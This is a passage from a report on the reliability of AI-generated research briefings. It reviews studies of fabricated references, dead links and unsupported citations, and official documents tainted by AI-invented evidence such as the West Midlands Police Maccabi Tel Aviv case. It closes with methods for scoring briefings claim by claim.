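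Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for lists of references in 40 fields of computer science, then searched for each title in bibliographic databases and on the web. Of 331,809 usable references, 50.3% had no close match. The share was 14.2% for DeepSeek, 21.8% for Claude Sonnet 4, 50.9% for GPT-5 and 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan. The researchers checked 400 of the unmatched references by hand and confirmed that 392 were invalid.

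The models did worst on recent work. About 28% of the references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with nearly 99% of those dated 2025. The models' training data contained little or no text about papers from 2025, but they still produced references with that date. A model without search is therefore most likely to invent references when someone asks for the latest studies, such as those on how much AI is speeding up AI research.

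These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use. Each prompt asked for 10, 20 or 30 references, so a model that could produce only six real ones had to invent the rest or list fewer than requested. Xu and colleagues call the results a controlled baseline. Turning on online search made no consistent difference, but enabling search does not guarantee that a model uses it.

Asking another model to check the list is unreliable. When Xu and colleagues asked the same 13 models to classify 50 valid and 50 invalid references, average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

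In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 2,889 correct references and 467 false ones from real scholarly manuscripts. GPT-5.2 caught 366 of the false references but also flagged 1,379 of the correct ones. It flagged no correct references on a cleaner set that the researchers made by altering official records, so a good score on clean examples is weak evidence of how well a model checks real reference lists. The researchers' own system, which looks up each reference on the web and in scholarly databases before judging it, caught 444 of the 467 false references and wrongly flagged 149 correct ones.

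Even that error rate produces many false alarms when invented references are rare. If 20 of 1,000 references are invented, such a system would catch about 19 of them and wrongly flag about 51 of the others. An aide should therefore check a flagged reference before concluding that it was invented.

### A preference for famous papers

When models cite real papers, they tend to cite famous ones. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that the real references from each of ten models had a median citation count between 359 and 1,132, while the medians for the four fields in the study were between 50 and 100. Human authors also prefer well-known work, so *Citing Less Critically* offers a fairer comparison. It found that models chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the papers human authors chose for the same purpose (3.6 times for GPT-5.1). The preference was strongest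 when the model cited a paper to endorse a claim.

Using a second model does not solve this. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) gave models from several companies the same real papers on one topic, hid signs of status and limited how many papers each model could cite. The models shared a preference, stemming from the papers' titles and abstracts, that the study did not detect in human experts. Even the best mixture of models removed less than half of the excess agreement.

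A famous paper may be the right source. But a briefing on frontier research could cite only real sources and still omit last month's most important experiment.

### Addresses from systems that search

Most briefing tools now search the web, so findings about references that models produce from memory do not apply to them directly. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) measured how often systems with search cite web addresses that fail. They used existing answers to 100 research questions from the DeepResearch Bench benchmark, and had three more models answer questions that experts in 32 fields wrote for ExpertQA.

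The abstract gives totals of 53,090 addresses from ten systems on DeepResearch Bench and 168,021 from the three models on ExpertQA. The paper's counts for the ten systems add up to only 23,269. The 53,090 figure probably includes other systems in the same collection that the researchers left out of the analysis.

A program requested each web address. The researchers classed an address as non-resolving if the site did not respond or returned any error code except one that usually means the site is blocking automated visitors. They then looked up each non-resolving address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They called the address stale if the archive had a copy from any date and hallucinated if it had none.

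| System on DeepResearch Bench | Links per question | Non-resolving | Classed as hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 113.1 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 41.2 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Eight models with ordinary search | 3.0–24.3 | 5.4–8.8% | 3.0–8.8% |

At these rates, a Gemini report with 113 links would contain about 15 invented addresses (113 × 0.133) and about six links to pages that had gone offline. An OpenAI report with 41 links would contain about 1.4 invented addresses (41 × 0.035) and about three links to offline pages. An aide who clicked on five links at random could easily miss all of them.

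Pooling the links gives a hallucination rate of 10.7% for the two deep research agents and 4.8% for the eight search models. Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent addresses more often, and suggest that an agent may blend address patterns from the many pages it reads. But Gemini's agent supplied 11,309 of the two agents' 15,430 links, so the pooled rate mostly reflects that agent. It did much worse than Google's search models, which had rates of 4.6% and 4.8%. OpenAI's agent did better than all four of OpenAI's search models, which had rates from 5.4% to 8.8%. Two agents with opposite results cannot show whether deep research agents in general invent addresses more often, and newer systems have since replaced both.

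On ExpertQA, 8.2% of links did not resolve. The rate was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper does not separate stale links from hallucinated ones in these results, so its headline range of 3% to 13% hallucinated comes only from DeepResearch Bench. Failure rates varied by field, from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude's rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare. GPT-5.1 gave about four times as many links per question as Gemini, but its links failed at twice the rate, so a longer list of links was not a more reliable one.

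### Are these rates lower bounds?

Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as conservative lower bounds, meaning that the true rates are probably higher. Their method does not justify that, because it counts a real page's address as invented if the page has gone offline and the Wayback Machine never copied it. They acknowledge this error in a footnote and in their limitations, but consider it smaller than the errors in the other direction.

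Treating every dead link without an archived copy as hallucinated could produce a large overcount. Suppose that out of 100 dead links, 40 were invented and 60 once led to real pages. If the archive has copies of 70% of the real pages, 42 links will be correctly identified as stale. The other 18 will be counted with the 40 inventions, for a total of 58 hallucinated addresses, which is 45% too many.

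Other errors lower the count. A made-up address may lead to a working page if the site redirects unknown addresses to its home page, and some of the blocked pages that the researchers set aside may be dead. The researchers opened 600 ambiguous cases in an ordinary browser and found that 89% were live or blocked. They take this as support for calling their count a lower bound, because the other 11% were dead links it had left out. But they did not test whether addresses already classed as hallucinated had ever existed. They also found that about half of the failed connections in the sample led to working or blocked sites, although the main count had treated failed connections as dead.

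The four OpenAI search models together produced about 110 dead links, and the archive had no copy of any of them. This suggests that many of the addresses were invented, because the archive would probably have held at least a few of the pages if many had been real. But there could be another explanation. For example, a tracking code at the end of each address could have stopped it from matching the archive's records.

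İlter's own audit shows how badly this kind of inference can fail. In January 2026 he reported that 17.0% of citations in 50 survey papers could not be found, and argued that this was a lower bound. He replaced the paper in November. His program had garbled references when reading them from PDFs, then treated the failed lookups as signs of fabrication. Using the papers' source files, he found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. None of the 13 were among the 939 citations flagged in the first version.

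Rao and colleagues did not extract their links from PDFs, so there is no reason to expect an error of that size. Still, the rate of 3% to 13% is best read as the share of links that failed and had no record in one archive, so the true share of invented addresses could be higher or lower.

### Repairing links

Rao and colleagues also released urlhealth, an 83-line program that a model can call while it writes. It sends a request to a URL and returns one of four labels: live, dead but archived, likely hallucinated, or unknown. The model can then replace a bad link and check again.

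The researchers gave the tool to three models for 435 ExpertQA questions. The share of links that did not resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, in another table in the paper, 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links are labeled as likely hallucinated, which is compatible with the 0.6% figure only if the table includes links that the model proposed and later dropped. The status of between 10% and 20% of each model's links remained unknown, mostly because sites blocked the program.

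A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, through as many as 14 rounds of correction. In its final answers, 7.5% of the links were not live. A developer could avoid relying on the model by having ordinary software remove every flagged link. Rao and colleagues also suggest allowing a system to output only addresses that it has visited.

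Neither remedy tests whether the cited page supports the claim. If a model replaces an invented URL with a working page on the same subject, the citation will pass the link check, but the page may still not support the claim, which is harder to notice than a dead link.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested whether cited links work and whether the pages support the claims. They had 14 models answer research questions by searching the web and writing cited reports, then fetched each cited page and used another model to judge whether it supported the claim. For each of the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to relevant pages, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. GPT-5.4 had one broken link in 2,159 checks,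 yet its sources supported only 47.7% of its claims. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest share of supported claims, at 76.8%.

Letting a model search more made its citations worse. The table shows the percentage of cited claims that the source supported at each limit on tool calls, such as searches.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
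| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

Onweller and colleagues suggest that models confuse facts from different pages as they gather more material. Strict marking may explain part of the low scores. The judge compared each source with the claim separately, so a claim that needed two sources together could fail against both, and uncertain cases counted as failures. People reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judgements. But scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% at every limit, so an aide who clicked the links in GPT-5.4's longest reports would have seen little sign of a problem.

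In an August 2025 audit, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues separated two citation problems. If a citation points to the wrong source but another listed source supports the claim, an aide can swap them. If no listed source supports the claim, the claim has to be removed unless someone finds new evidence. For GPT-5's deep research tool, 79.1% of citations were accurate, and 12.5% of relevant statements had no support in any listed source. For Perplexity's, 58.0% of citations were accurate, and 97.5% of relevant statements had no support. The paper reports the accuracy of Gemini's citations as 50.3% in a table but 40.3% in the text. A model judged whether sources supported statements, and its ratings correlated only moderately with people's (0.62), so small differences between products mean little.

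### Where the support gets lost

Many agents consist of several models that pass notes to one another. One searches for pages and condenses them, another writes research notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced faulty sentences back through three such open-source systems in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*. Citations fully supported 58.7% of the claims that needed them in Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% in MS-Agent and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit, which uses a much smaller model.

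Models made few mistakes when they condensed one page at a time. In AI-Q, 3.8% of short extracts from single pages were faulty, compared with 70.8% of sampled sentences in research notes that combined several pages. Most of the errors in AI-Q's final reports arose at the orchestrator, and about 70% of those were missing or incomplete citations for statements that the orchestrator's material supported. TrajectoryKit's errors were more serious. Its orchestrator often made up a precise statistic and cited a real source that did not contain it.

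Hirsch and colleagues tried two repairs on AI-Q. In one, they gave the orchestrator the original extracts instead of the research notes, and in the other, they told it not to use information without a citation. Each repair raised the share of supported claims from about 64.5% to just under 70%, with no clear change in report quality. The standard error on each figure is three to four points, so the true gain could be small. Nearly a third of claims still lacked full support after either repair.

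Later edits can undo such gains. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found that when users asked OpenAI's deep research agent to revise a report, the report lost an average of 7.0 supported claims and 11.2 citations. After Perplexity's Sonar agent reviewed its own work, 68% of its reports had no citations. An aide who asks for a shorter version therefore has to check the citations in that version, even if the first draft was sound.

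### Checking the claims that matter

Nobody in a busy office will read 113 sources, but a decision usually depends on only a few claims. Staff can ask the agent to copy the exact passage it relied on for each one. Ordinary software can confirm that the passage appears on the cited page, which exposes invented quotations and dead links. A person then has to judge whether the passage supports the claim as written. The efficiency figure from *TasteVal* would pass the software check, but a reader would still have to notice that it does not measure a whole laboratory's speed.

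The cited passage may also be wrong. A briefing can accurately cite a press release that misstates an experiment, or a paper whose own references are invented. Existing benchmarks score citation support as one part of a report's quality, but *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, found none that checks every step from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source. For now, someone in the office has to judge whether the source is reliable.

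## How invented evidence reached official documents

Since 2025, official documents in several countries have contained false claims or references that came, or probably came, from an AI model. In each case, officials or consultants approved the document before anyone found the errors. The best-documented case is a British police force's risk assessment for a football match, because inspectors and a parliamentary committee later examined the force's plans, letters and recorded meetings.

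### A match that never took place

Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. West Midlands Police briefed the city's safety advisory group, a panel of local bodies, and recommended keeping the visiting fans out. The group advised Aston Villa to give them no tickets. After an international outcry, the Home Secretary asked the Chief Inspector of Constabulary, Sir Andy Cooke, to examine the evidence behind the police recommendation.

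Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter dated 14 January, gave preliminary findings from about 200 documents and 20 interviews. In a written report to the safety advisory group, the force had said Maccabi's most recent match in the United Kingdom was against West Ham on 9 November 2023, but the two clubs did not play that match. The Chief Constable, Craig Guildford, told the inspectors that the force had not used AI to prepare the report. Another interviewee said the reference to the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination".

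The next day, Guildford (2026) sent Parliament's Home Affairs Committee a letter that traced the error through the force. The intelligence manager ran the Copilot search on 5 September and emailed the result that day to the silver commander, the officer in charge of planning the operation. The silver commander noted the match in the plan. On 17 September the intelligence manager briefed the gold group, which set the strategy, on the match at its first meeting. The match then appeared in the written report dated 23 October, which the advisory group considered the following day.

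The false match circulated inside the force for nearly seven weeks before it reached the advisory group in writing. A football officer had also searched Google for Maccabi's last British match, but that did not stop the error. Anyone who looked up West Ham's results for November 2023 could have found the mistake in minutes.

### The advice came before the written report

The advisory group advised a ban on 16 October, after hearing oral briefings on 7 October and that day. Cooke reviewed recordings of both and found that the first was not materially inaccurate, apart from another officer's remark about the number of flags burned, and that the second did not repeat the errors in the force's letters and reports. This casts doubt on the common account that the invented match led to the ban. An August 2026 update from the police watchdog, the IOPC, comes close to that account when it describes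 the briefing presented on 24 October as having "underpinned the decision".

The group had not heard about the false match when it first advised a ban. Its chair, facing heavy public criticism, later asked the force to set out its evidence in a written report. The group intended to use the report to reconsider the decision, so the false match could have helped keep the ban in place.

The false match may still have influenced the original advice. The force's commanders had known of it since September, and Cooke notes that the inaccuracies would have been in their minds when they made their recommendation. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), published in February, draws on confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about earlier disorder in Amsterdam, like the match, came from a Copilot query. The gold commander included some information from an AI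 search in a letter to the group's chair on 10 October, six days before the group advised the ban.

This does not show whether the group would have decided differently without AI. The force also had genuine intelligence that local tension was high, and it expected large protests. Dutch police had told the force that they would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again, although they later explained that this was because of disorder by both the fans and local people.

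### Seven more errors

Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the written report and attributes only the West Ham match to AI.

| What the force wrote | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| 5,000 Dutch officers policed the Amsterdam match | Dutch commanders said 1,200, and the force's own records said about 2,000 |
| More than 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The force had run several sources together and stated the result as fact |
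| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police described one flag pulled down, and official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Official reports mention one alleged assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter was thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
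| Several Dutch officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

The count of one in eight is based on what inspectors knew in January. Given the committee's later evidence, AI probably contributed to more of these errors, but the committee does not say how many.

At least one of the claims has a plausible human explanation. Dutch commanders said they had told the force that 5,000 officers were deployed in Paris for a match involving Israel's national team. Someone may have attached that number to the wrong city. Guildford later called the figure a "professional assumption". Nobody can check the figure against the original handwritten notes of the meeting, because the officer who took them copied them into an email eight days later and did not keep them.

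Apart from the West Ham match, every error made the Amsterdam disorder look worse or made Maccabi's fans look more responsible for it. If the errors had only been careless, a few would probably have had the opposite effect. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief, had influenced the force's recommendation and how strongly the force presented it. He found no evidence that antisemitism or malign intent was behind it.

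The force also left things out. In early September it had high-confidence intelligence that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match, but according to the committee, its evidence to the advisory group focused heavily on the risk from Maccabi's fans. The force asked Dutch police about the club but apparently did not ask police in countries where it had played more recently. It consulted representatives of Birmingham's Jewish community only after recommending the ban. Each omission made the case for a ban look stronger, and nothing in the evidence links any of them to AI.

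### Why the force's own checks failed

Some of the material in the written report had not passed through the force's intelligence structure, the staff and procedures meant to validate such information. The officer in charge of intelligence for the operation did not help prepare the report. Cooke concluded that the force had therefore relied on some material it had not validated.

Sending all the material through that structure might still not have caught the West Ham match, because the force's own intelligence manager had found it. Once the manager had included it in an email, other officers had reason to treat it as verified intelligence. The committee also saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff did not at first tell Guildford about it.

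Guildford then gave Parliament two wrong explanations. On 1 December he told the committee that the match had come from "social media scraping" and denied that AI was involved. On 6 January he said that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. Others in the force knew about Copilot by then, but Guildford wrote that he found out only on 9 January. The committee accepted that he had not misled it intentionally, but criticised "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

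The people outside the force responsible for questioning it did little better. The committee found that the advisory group accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that the group had to ask for more afterwards, although the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. Simon Foster, the elected police commissioner, had written to Guildford asking him to explain inconsistencies in the force's evidence. But he told the committee he was satisfied with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence, though his inquiries were continuing. In the same session, Foster quoted at length from a Dutch inspectorate's report that contradicted the force's account. The committee concluded that, until further information came out, Foster appeared to put defending Guildford ahead of holding him to account.

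### Seven references in a US health policy

In the West Midlands case, a member of staff and then the Chief Constable confirmed that someone had used AI. In a similar American case, a judge inferred the use of AI from the references.

In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued new conditions for its grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Two funding notices required programmes to promote "body literacy", which the department described as understanding how a healthy body works. Four plaintiffs, including two counties that had lost grants, challenged the policy in court. One of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, looked up the seven articles that the notices cited in support of body literacy.

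Talmor could not find five of the seven references as cited. Two appeared to be completely made up, and the other three had titles similar to real articles in different journals. In August, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2026) quoted this evidence and called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". The judge, Christopher Cooper, did not cite any admission by the department or any record of someone using a chatbot. The pattern fits what models do when they write references from memory, but it does not identify the tool or the person who used it.

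According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), the real articles did not support the department's claims either. One was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners, but the notices cited it on how adolescents make sexual decisions. Another reviewed fertility-tracking methods of family planning, but the notices cited it for the claim that girls taught body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent. Correcting the journal names would therefore have left the claims unsupported.

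The false references hid a lack of evidence. Congress requires the larger of the two grant programmes to repeat approaches already "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". But one of the notices mentioned a "near absence" of national standards for teaching body literacy, and on the evidence before the court, no pregnancy prevention curriculum both centred on body literacy and met the other new requirements. An official who checked the seven articles would have had to ask whether the body literacy requirement had any scientific basis.

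Cooper (2026), in *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, blocked the policy until a final ruling, to the extent set out in his opinion. He had several reasons besides the false citations. The notices told programmes to avoid "gender ideology" and the "normalization" of sexual activity without defining either. The department had also given no evidence for requiring abstinence-only teaching everywhere. The false citations therefore contributed to the decision, but might not have been enough to block the policy on their own.

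Some reporting on the case was less careful than the opinion. Judge Cooper, ruling on an early record, wrote that the studies appeared either not to exist or not to support the claims. According to Crosscheck's summary, he found that the department built its policy on citations that "do not exist". HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now* correctly notes that the ruling does not decide who ultimately wins, but it credits Cooper with finding that two articles appeared to be invented, when he was quoting a lawyer for one side. An agent summarising the case from these two articles would repeat both errors.

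### Other cases, with and without an admission

Deloitte acknowledged using AI in two reports for governments. One, a 2025 report for Australia's employment department, reviewed the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The report contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version disclosed that the firm had used GPT-4o, and Deloitte repaid the final instalment of its fee. The figures often given in news accounts, A$440,000 or US$290,000, are the approximate price of the whole report, not the refund.

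The other, a health workforce plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, also cited papers that did not exist. Deloitte said it had not used AI to write the plan, but had used it to support a small number of citations. Even this limited use can introduce invented evidence.

The US government's May 2025 report "Make Our Children Healthy Again" cited studies that did not exist. The White House blamed formatting problems, and the government replaced the report with a corrected version. Some web addresses in the original contained a marker that ChatGPT attaches to its citations, which is strong evidence that someone used ChatGPT to find or format those references. The marker reveals little about who or what wrote the surrounding text.

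At least 6 of the 67 references (9%) in South Africa's draft AI policy were false, as were 26 of 492 footnotes (5%) in work by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. In the American funding notices, five of the seven references that Talmor checked were faulty (71%). These percentages are a poor guide to which document was least reliable, because the South African count is a minimum and a single false reference can matter more than 26 if a decision depends on it.

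### Bans, disclosure and contracts

West Midlands Police has since barred the use of AI in similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). A ban gives managers a clear rule to enforce, but the Copilot search was already unauthorised, so a force also needs a record of which tools staff use to check whether they are following the rule. According to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026), police in England and Wales stopped using AI in court statements in June because of similar worries about accuracy.

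The IOPC is investigating former Chief Constable Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other senior officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. Guildford allegedly failed to ensure proper scrutiny of the written report. The IOPC stresses that its notices to the five do not mean disciplinary proceedings will follow.

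Police Professional also describes the final inspection report, published in September 2026. The inspectors want the College of Policing, which sets professional standards, to cover AI in its guidance on handling intelligence. Chief constables would have to apply "robust quality assurance checks" to any intelligence or risk assessment produced with the help of AI. New guidance, due by the end of the year, would tell members of safety advisory groups to declare where they have used AI and have a person verify anything it generated.

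The West Midlands case exposes a weakness in disclosure rules. If Guildford had signed a declaration in December that the force had not used AI, it would have been false, though he would have believed it. A declaration is reliable only if the records behind it are, so whoever first copies a claim from a chatbot has to label it, and the label has to stay with the claim. The intelligence manager could have written in the email, "From Copilot, not yet checked against a fixture list." Every later reader would then have known to check it. A general statement on the last page that "AI assisted in preparing this report" would not have told them which claims to check.

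Governments that buy research can put similar duties into contracts. A useful clause would require the contractor to name the tools it used and the parts of the report they contributed to, and to supply the source passage that supports each important claim. It could also let the buyer withhold payment until someone has checked a sample of those claims. The Australian department recovered part of its money, but only after it had published the report.

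Congress has rules on how its staff may use AI but enforces them loosely. Text pasted from a chatbot has already appeared in the summary of an amendment, and a busy member may read only the summary. Stray chatbot text is easy to notice, but a fluent summary that misdescribed the amendment would be much harder to catch and could do more harm.

### Whether "a human checks it" works

Almost every rule about AI in government relies on a person to check the output. Fourie and colleagues, who proposed the CRAFT principles for using language models responsibly in policymaking, likewise want experts to critique a model's first overview. These cases suggest that this check often fails when nobody has defined what the person must do.

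The reference to the West Ham match passed through five stages: the intelligence manager, the silver commander, the gold meeting, the most senior level of the force (which approved the written report) and the advisory group. If each had an independent 50% chance of catching the error, it would get past all five only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). But if the last four assumed that the first had checked it, it would get through 50% of the time. Adding more readers would then make no difference, though each new approval would make the document look safer.

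People can also hold on to a belief when they already have evidence against it. The force had reviewed official Dutch reports, which confirmed that the person thrown into the canal was a Maccabi supporter. It still wrote that Maccabi's fans had thrown members of the public into the river. Asking commanders to reread the written report would probably not have helped unless they also had to compare its claims with the Dutch reports.

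The checks that worked required no knowledge of how language models work. The checkers had a reason to doubt the document, and they checked it against outside sources. Talmor, whose clients stood to lose their funding, searched for each article. *The Sunday Times* asked Dutch police about the claims in the force's report, and the Dutch police did not recognise some of them. Cooke's inspectors then compared those claims with official Dutch reports.

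A handful of failures can't establish how often human checks succeed, because an official who deletes an invented reference before publication usually leaves no public trace. The cases are better evidence of how checks fail. Officers passed on a claim without saying where it came from, and senior people approved a document without opening its sources.

An office can guard against both by naming one person, who did not write the briefing, to check the claims that the decision depends on and record what they looked up for each. Suppose a briefing on how much AI is speeding up AI research states that one laboratory has doubled its output. The checker would write down the original source, what the laboratory measured and the date, and would look for at least one finding that points the other way. If the entry is blank, the minister can see that nobody has checked the claim.

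### Why false references dominate the known cases

Most of the public cases involve invented references. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) lists five times that AI errors embarrassed governments. Invented references are not necessarily the most common or most harmful fault in AI briefings, but they are the easiest to find and prove. A reporter can search for a title, find nothing and publish the result the same day.

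The West Midlands errors also differed in how much they mattered and how easily they could be disproved. Anyone could check a list of results and see that the West Ham match never took place, and it became the best-known error. The claims about Amsterdam mattered more, because the force's view of what happened there was the "tipping point" for recommending a ban. Disproving them took official Dutch reports and interviews with Dutch commanders. Even then, Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch police had said at the meeting on 1 October.

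Sycophancy and omission are even harder to expose, because the references in a one-sided report can all be real. Officials could defend leaving out a study as a matter of judgement, and nobody would have grounds to call it an AI error unless the office had kept the prompt and the search results.

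## How briefings are scored

An office that wants to measure omission has to decide what a good briefing would contain before it reads one. Rating how well a briefing reads is easier, but models write clear prose whether or not they have left something out. GPT-4o's account of carbon removal was readable but included none of the scientists' figures.

### Why resemblance is a poor measure

The easiest automatic method is to compare a briefing with one an expert wrote. ROUGE, a family of measures from research on summarisation, counts the words and phrases that two texts share. BERTScore turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, then measures how closely the words in the two texts match. Wu and colleagues compared scientists' policy briefs with versions written by models, and show how both measures can fail.

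To test ROUGE, researchers reworded the policy implications in a brief on a paper about central banks and climate risk, without changing the meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reworded text scored 0.41 for shared single words and 0.16 for shared word pairs. To test BERTScore, they deleted one section after another from a model's brief on the same paper.

| What remained of the brief | BERTScore |
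|---|---|
| Everything | 0.864 |
| All but the policy implications | 0.867 |
| Title, policy problem and findings | 0.869 |
| Title and policy problem | 0.849 |
| Title | 0.826 |

Each test used a single brief. BERTScores also tend to fall within a narrow band, so the drop to 0.826 may mean more than it seems to. But a brief with no methods or policy implications should not score higher than the complete one.

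Similar wording can also hide a large factual difference. Dzebo and Kappe (2026) note in *Classifying and benchmarking LLM-extracted summaries for policy evaluation* that generic language models treat "achieved 40% of the target" and "achieved 90% of the target" as nearly identical. *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM RAG Deployment* (2026) found the same problem in full answers. Answers from a model called Apertus were as similar in meaning to the reference answers as GPT-5's were, but they were correct less often, by 15 to 27 percentage points.

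### Scoring a briefing claim by claim

A better method is to have experts list the points a briefing must contain, and give each one a weight, before they see any briefing. A point that could change the decision might get a weight of 3, and useful background a weight of 1. Two experts can draft lists separately, compare them to see how much they disagree, and then settle their differences.

The scorer then splits the briefing into claims that can each be true or false independently. "AI writes most of the code and has doubled the pace of research" contains two. The scorer looks up the source for each claim and records whether it supports the claim as written. If *n* is the number of factual claims and *u* the number that their sources do not support, then

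unsupported-claim rate = *u* / *n*.

Next, the scorer goes through the experts' list and marks each point that the briefing makes accurately. If *w*ᵢ is the weight of point *i*, and *c*ᵢ is 1 when the briefing contains the point and 0 when it does not, then

weighted coverage = Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ.

ResearchRubrics, a benchmark of research reports, adds penalties to this formula. According to *Dr.Credit* (2026), some items have negative weights, so a report loses marks for containing them. An office could give a negative weight to a known error, such as treating a gain in coding speed as a gain in research speed.

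Finally, the scorer compares the confidence of each claim with the strength of its evidence. A single briefing has too few claims for the calibration table described earlier, so the scorer can mark each claim as too strong, about right or too weak. Marks from many briefings will show whether a tool tends to overstate or understate its claims.

### An accurate briefing with poor coverage

Suppose an aide asks how much AI is speeding up AI research and receives this invented briefing:

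> At Google DeepMind, the share of code changes made largely by AI rose from 44% in April 2026 to 91% in September. In November the lab's chief called AI self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. In tests published in October, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments for seven small research tasks and used computing time about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human.

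All four claims are true, so the unsupported-claim rate is 0 / 4 = 0. The experts' list might look like this:

| Point | Weight | In the briefing? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's October report found no significant overall acceleration | 3 | No |
| Speeding up one part of research speeds up the whole by less | 3 | No |
| DeepMind's chief called self-improvement a major factor in recent gains | 2 | Yes |
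| Opus 5.5 was about 2.3 times as efficient at choosing experiments | 2 | Yes |
| The 95% interval for that figure runs from 1.15 to 4.37 | 2 | No |
| About 88% of DeepMind's code changes still needed human guidance or contributions | 2 | No |
| AI's share of DeepMind's code changes rose sharply | 1 | Yes |

The weights add up to 15 and the briefing earns 5, so its weighted coverage is 33%. An unweighted count would give three points out of seven, or 43%, which overstates the coverage because the most important points are missing. The sentence about cost earns nothing because its point is not on the list. A legislator who read only this briefing would probably conclude that AI is speeding up research a great deal. Adding two sentences to cover the two points with a weight of 3 would raise weighted coverage to 73%.

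Coverage alone is easy to inflate, because a forty-page report could mention every point but make the important ones hard to find. The scorer therefore has to set a length limit and report coverage alongside the unsupported-claim rate.

### Sci2Pol-Bench

Wu and colleagues built Sci2Pol-Bench, the first benchmark for turning a scientific paper into a policy brief. It uses 85 papers from four *Nature* journals and the *Journal of Health and Social Behavior*, all by authors who also published a brief of their paper for policymakers. The 18 tasks follow five stages of writing a brief. The human scores in the table are averages for two paid evaluators who attempted a sample of the questions. Grok 3 had the best overall score of the models.

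| Stage | Tasks | What the model does | Grok 3 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocompletion | 4 | Picks the next sentence or reorders shuffled ones | 50.8 | 85.5 |
| Understanding | 2 | Identifies the role of a sentence and answers science questions | 80.1 | 95.0 |
| Summarisation | 4 | Condenses passages about the problem, findings, methods or implications | 83.3 | 92.0 |
| Generation | 5 | Writes each section, then a whole brief, from the full paper | 86.7 | 91.9 |
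| Verification | 3 | Judges whether a source supports a claim | 85.4 | 96.0 |

Across all 18 tasks, the evaluators averaged about 91.5 and Grok 3 averaged 77.0. On writing briefs, the gap was only about five points. Much of the rest came from guessing the next sentence and reordering shuffled sentences, which briefing tools aren't asked to do. The writing comparison is rough because each evaluator did only three examples of each writing task.

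All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are history rather than a guide to what an office could buy now.

| Model | All 18 tasks | Writing a full brief |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (beta) | 77.0 | 89.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.1 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 74.8 | 75.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 73.4 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4o | 72.1 | 68.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.4 | 80.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.4 | 74.8 |
| Mistral Large | 70.2 | 73.2 |
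| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69.6 | 65.6 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 68.9 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.5 | 75.7 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 56.6 | 59.1 |

An office choosing a tool by the overall average would have ranked GPT-4o above Gemma 3 27B, although Gemma scored 12 points higher on full briefs.

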